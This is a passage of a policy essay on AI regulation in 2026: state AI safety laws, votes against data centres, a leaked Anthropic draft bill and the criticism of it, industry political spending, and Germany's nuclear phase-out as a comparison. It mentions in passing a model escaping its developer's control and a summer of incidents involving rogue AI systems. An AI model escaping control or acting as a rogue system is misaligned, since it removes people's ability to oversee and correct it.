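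Illinois, the exception, kept its audit requirement and passed the bill with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president hadn't acted because many of them were captive to special interests (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

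The RAISE Act's fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies it covers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. In *Trust or Check?*, fines had to exceed the cost of safety, but a company that could save $5 million by skipping a set of tests would come out ahead even after paying the higher fine once, unless it also lost customers over the news.

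The laws target severe harm. California's threshold is more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A scheme like Robodebt would fall outside it, however many people received false debts, and so would a hiring tool that rejects good applicants. The European Union's rules are broader and also cover violations of people's rights.

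Within that narrow field, the laws deal with failures the public could never find by being suspicious. No user can check whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Incident reports help if the company notices a problem and admits it, and whistleblower protection helps if the company notices but keeps quiet, as Cruise did about its robotaxi. If the company hasn't noticed the problem, someone else has to look for it, and of the three laws only Illinois's requires that.

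### The votes against data centres

Voters had a much more direct say in November 2026, when they decided 41 local measures in ten states on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and several others banned all data centres.

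Earlier votes had gone the same way. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted roughly two to one to restrict future data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres with 88% of the vote (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

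Towns that hold such a vote are usually ones where opponents have organised, so the results can't be taken as a national average. But opposition extends well beyond those towns, at least in Ohio, where 71% of people polled in October favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

Voters made these decisions themselves, so public opinion clearly caused them, but it is much less clear that distrust of AI caused the opinion. Voters told reporters they were worried about electricity and water use, noise and land use. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control to the list. Monterey Park's campaigners asked people to protect air quality, drinking water and utility rates. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to a fight over pollution that Black environmental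 organisations have led for years. Many of these voters might have opposed another heavy industrial site, such as an aluminium smelter, just as firmly.

Dislike of AI may still have added to the majorities. Residents who expect AI to take their jobs have less reason to put up with a data centre's noise. A pollster could measure this effect by describing the same building to two random groups of residents, telling one that it would train AI models and the other that it would store hospital records. Data centres were also an issue in the 2025 elections, but Fortune (2025) noted afterwards that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with that issue in mind.

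The complaints are legitimate, and a ban spares the town the noise, but it doesn't address errors in AI systems. A company that builds in the next county can train the same model and test it no differently. Port Washington's measure also restricts only future data centres, and the city already had a large project. State politicians don't always do what voters want, either. Maine's legislature passed a pause on construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState.

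### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft required outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models, but evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

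Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court had to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but not how leaving it available might harm the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

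The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework Anthropic proposes there.

Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the main criticisms. The firmest promise was to rewrite the part of the bill on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough", so that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. Cimino defended the court's role in blocking models but agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which came from California's law. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*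 (2026), thought it left the bill's central faults in place. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the principles include compulsory testing by government agencies or government-licensed organisations, and a government power to block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. These measures are close to what the critics had said was missing.

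The evidence that criticism caused the October promise is strong for its kind, since Cimino was openly replying to that criticism. The cause of the November principles is less clear. Amodei had already called for slower development in September, and Cimino had said that some of those ideas were too new to be in the draft. Democrats had also won control of Congress in the meantime, which made stricter laws more likely whatever Anthropic proposed. The revised bill will be a better test than the principles, because principles are easier to announce than to write into a bill.

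This pressure came from lawyers, campaigners and writers who had read the text and could say which sections were weak, not from the general public. General distrust of AI companies may have made the criticism more damaging, but no one would have learned from distrust alone that self-certified evaluators were a problem.

### How companies respond

Companies that face a distrustful public can accept more checks or try to change the politics. Amodei's essay describes some checks that Anthropic has accepted. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

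Amodei says Anthropic took these steps for safety, and argues that they spread because good practices attract staff, which leads rivals to copy the practices. Public distrust plays little part in his account. The steps are also all voluntary, so Anthropic could drop them. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could put everyone at risk.

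Others have put money into politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million pledged. The group favours a single national AI policy over differing state laws, and the first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In November, an affiliated organisation announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national policy. Anthropic has spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

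Such spending can work without changing anyone's opinion of AI. A legislator who expects that sponsoring a safety bill will bring a few million dollars of hostile advertising may never write one, even if most voters would have supported it. This effect would be hard to detect, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

### Political capital or diffuse discontent

Some observers think broad distrust gives safety rules the political support they need. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had used the midterms to show they were "unhappy about AI," and that Democrats seemed to be taking this seriously. Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans may now cooperate too. Hashim says the opportunity for AI policy is wide open and wants advocates to use it to push for stronger bills. On this view, voters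 don't need to understand auditing, because specialists can supply the details once politicians want to be seen to act.

Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Democrats to try to legislate but President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. Distrust of the regulator also appears partisan in Pew's figures. Hostility to data centres is less partisan, and Fortune found it among Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley as well as on the left.

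Who gets to use public concern is also disputed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the leading company's guidance. A rule that slows every developer equally would preserve the leader's advantage. The rule could still be a good one, but that advantage is a reason to have someone other than the leader write it.

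Hashim attributes the political change to a summer of incidents involving rogue AI systems and to warnings from AI companies' employees, and the federal response to Mythos fits that explanation. Distrust was already widespread by then. It seems to have made politicians readier to respond to a particular event, but not to have determined what they did. Politicians can also satisfy uneasy voters by opposing data centres, without ever voting for an audit. Sherrod Brown, who won an Ohio Senate seat in November, made data centres a central part of his campaign.

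### What Germany's nuclear phase-out cost

Successful public pressure can be expensive, as in Germany's decision to give up nuclear power. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, amid large protests, the government shut eight of the 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The German reactors were no more dangerous than the year before, so public opinion is a likely cause of the reversal, although the accident also gave ministers new reason to doubt official estimates of the risk.

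*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, uses hourly data on power plants to model how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. In their 2019 working paper, the economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimated cost to €3–8 billion a year but still attributed most of it to deaths from pollution.

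The estimate assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power either way. Critics can object that the phase-out and the subsidies for renewables came from the same political movement, and that one might not have happened without the other. If keeping the reactors had slowed the growth of renewables, closing them did less harm than estimated. The death figure also relies on other studies of how pollution affects health, and it should shrink as Germany burns less coal.

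Defenders of the reactors also have to count accidents. If closing the reactors causes 1,100 deaths a year, it would save lives overall only if it prevented an accident that killed 10,000 people about once every nine years. No plausible accident rate comes near that, though this calculation leaves out the cost of evacuating a region. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI with any confidence, because experts disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is, so the German case doesn't show that slowing AI would do more harm than good. Opponents of nuclear power were mostly not campaigning for coal, but the case does show that the result of rejecting a technology depends on what replaces it.

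### Bans that companies can move away from

A town's ban on data centres applies only within the town. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so a developer would have to give up its New York customers as well as move its computers to another state to escape it. That makes a state law with modest fines harder to avoid than a town's outright ban, and a federal law would be harder still.

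If enough towns refused data centres, the shortage could slow AI development everywhere. Whether that made AI safer would depend on what companies did with the time. Anthropic named the work it meant to do during its two-month delay, though outsiders must rely on the company's own statements and whatever its evaluators report. A company waiting for a building permit has no such task, and might spend the months testing its models or looking for another site.

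Legislators could use the delay to check a model's safety by barring its release until an independent evaluator has finished testing it. Voters who want that rule would have to ask for it specifically, since legislators can't infer it from a vote against a data centre or a general complaint about AI. They would also have to keep asking after the bill is introduced, because legislators in New York and California dropped the requirement for outside evaluation between the early drafts and the final law.
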